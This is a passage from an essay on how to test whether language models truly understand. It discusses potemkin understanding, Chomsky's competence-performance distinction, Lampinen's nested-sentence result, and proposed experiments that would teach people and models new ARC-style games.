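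Mancoridis and colleagues named this *potemkin understanding*, after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. Their main point is that an exam that tests people's understanding may not test a model's. A teacher can infer from a few questions that a student understands rhyme schemes, because teachers know how people misunderstand them and choose questions that catch those mistakes. If a model can misunderstand rhyme in ways that no person would, it may pass the same exam without understanding rhyme.

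The models in the experiment date from 2024 and early 2025. Nobody seems to have repeated it on models like Astra, so its failure rates are weak evidence of how those models would do. The point about exams applies to any model, though, including one that does well at ARC. *PotARCin* tests whether a model that gives the right output for an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle has a rule it can reuse in closely related problems, or only the one answer.

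### When a failure shows that an ability is missing

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished *competence*, what a speaker knows about her language, from *performance*, what she does with it on a given occasion. Most English speakers easily understand "The rat the cat chased ate the cheese." They get lost in "The cheese the rat the cat chased ate was stale", although it applies the same rule once more. They still know the rule but have run out of short-term memory, and they can work the sentence out with a pencil and a minute to spare.

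One group of researchers found that language models did worse than people on nested sentences. Andrew Lampinen noticed in 2022 that the people had received instructions and practice, but the models had not. When he put a few examples in the prompt, a large model did better than the people had, so the original experiment had apparently measured the difference in preparation.

A determined defender could use this distinction to blame every failure on performance. To be believed, the defender should name the obstacle, remove it and show that the ability appears. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.6 Sol when it restored the model's memory of its own reasoning. The reversal curse partly meets this test, since it usually disappears when the fact is in the prompt. GPT-4o's failed rhyme is harder to excuse, because the model had just stated the rule and could tell that its word broke it. It failed to use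 the rule and its ability to check together when it chose the word, which would be a serious failing in a poet.

### Teaching people and models the same games

An experiment could settle the matter by testing people and models on games that researchers wrote after the models' training ended, with rules unlike those of the existing ARC games. Both would get the same number of turns to practise and comparable ways of remembering what they had tried. The researchers would record how quickly each improved.

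The researchers would then change the games. If blue squares fell in the original, red ones might fall in the new version, or players might have to stop the squares from landing. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) proposes similar controlled variations on ARC puzzles to test whether a solver can apply the same abstract rule to them. The researchers could also ask each player to spot illegal moves and explain the game to a beginner. A month later, they would bring the players back for a related game and let the models keep any notes they had made.

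If the models learned as quickly as people and coped equally well with the changes, it would be very hard to argue that they only store knowledge. If they mastered the original games but failed when the colours changed, the critics would be right that the scores had measured something shallower than a grasp of the rules. If a model did well on the day but showed no benefit a month later, its weakness would be in lasting learning rather than in reasoning about new problems.

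Researchers would need a separate experiment to test how much the amount of training data matters. They could train a model on about as much language as a child hears, perhaps with video and a simulated body, and give it the same new games. If it learned them quickly, the critics' argument from efficiency would fail too. If only models trained on trillions of words could do it, Chollet could fairly say that training is an inefficient way to learn by human standards, even though it produces a model that learns quickly.
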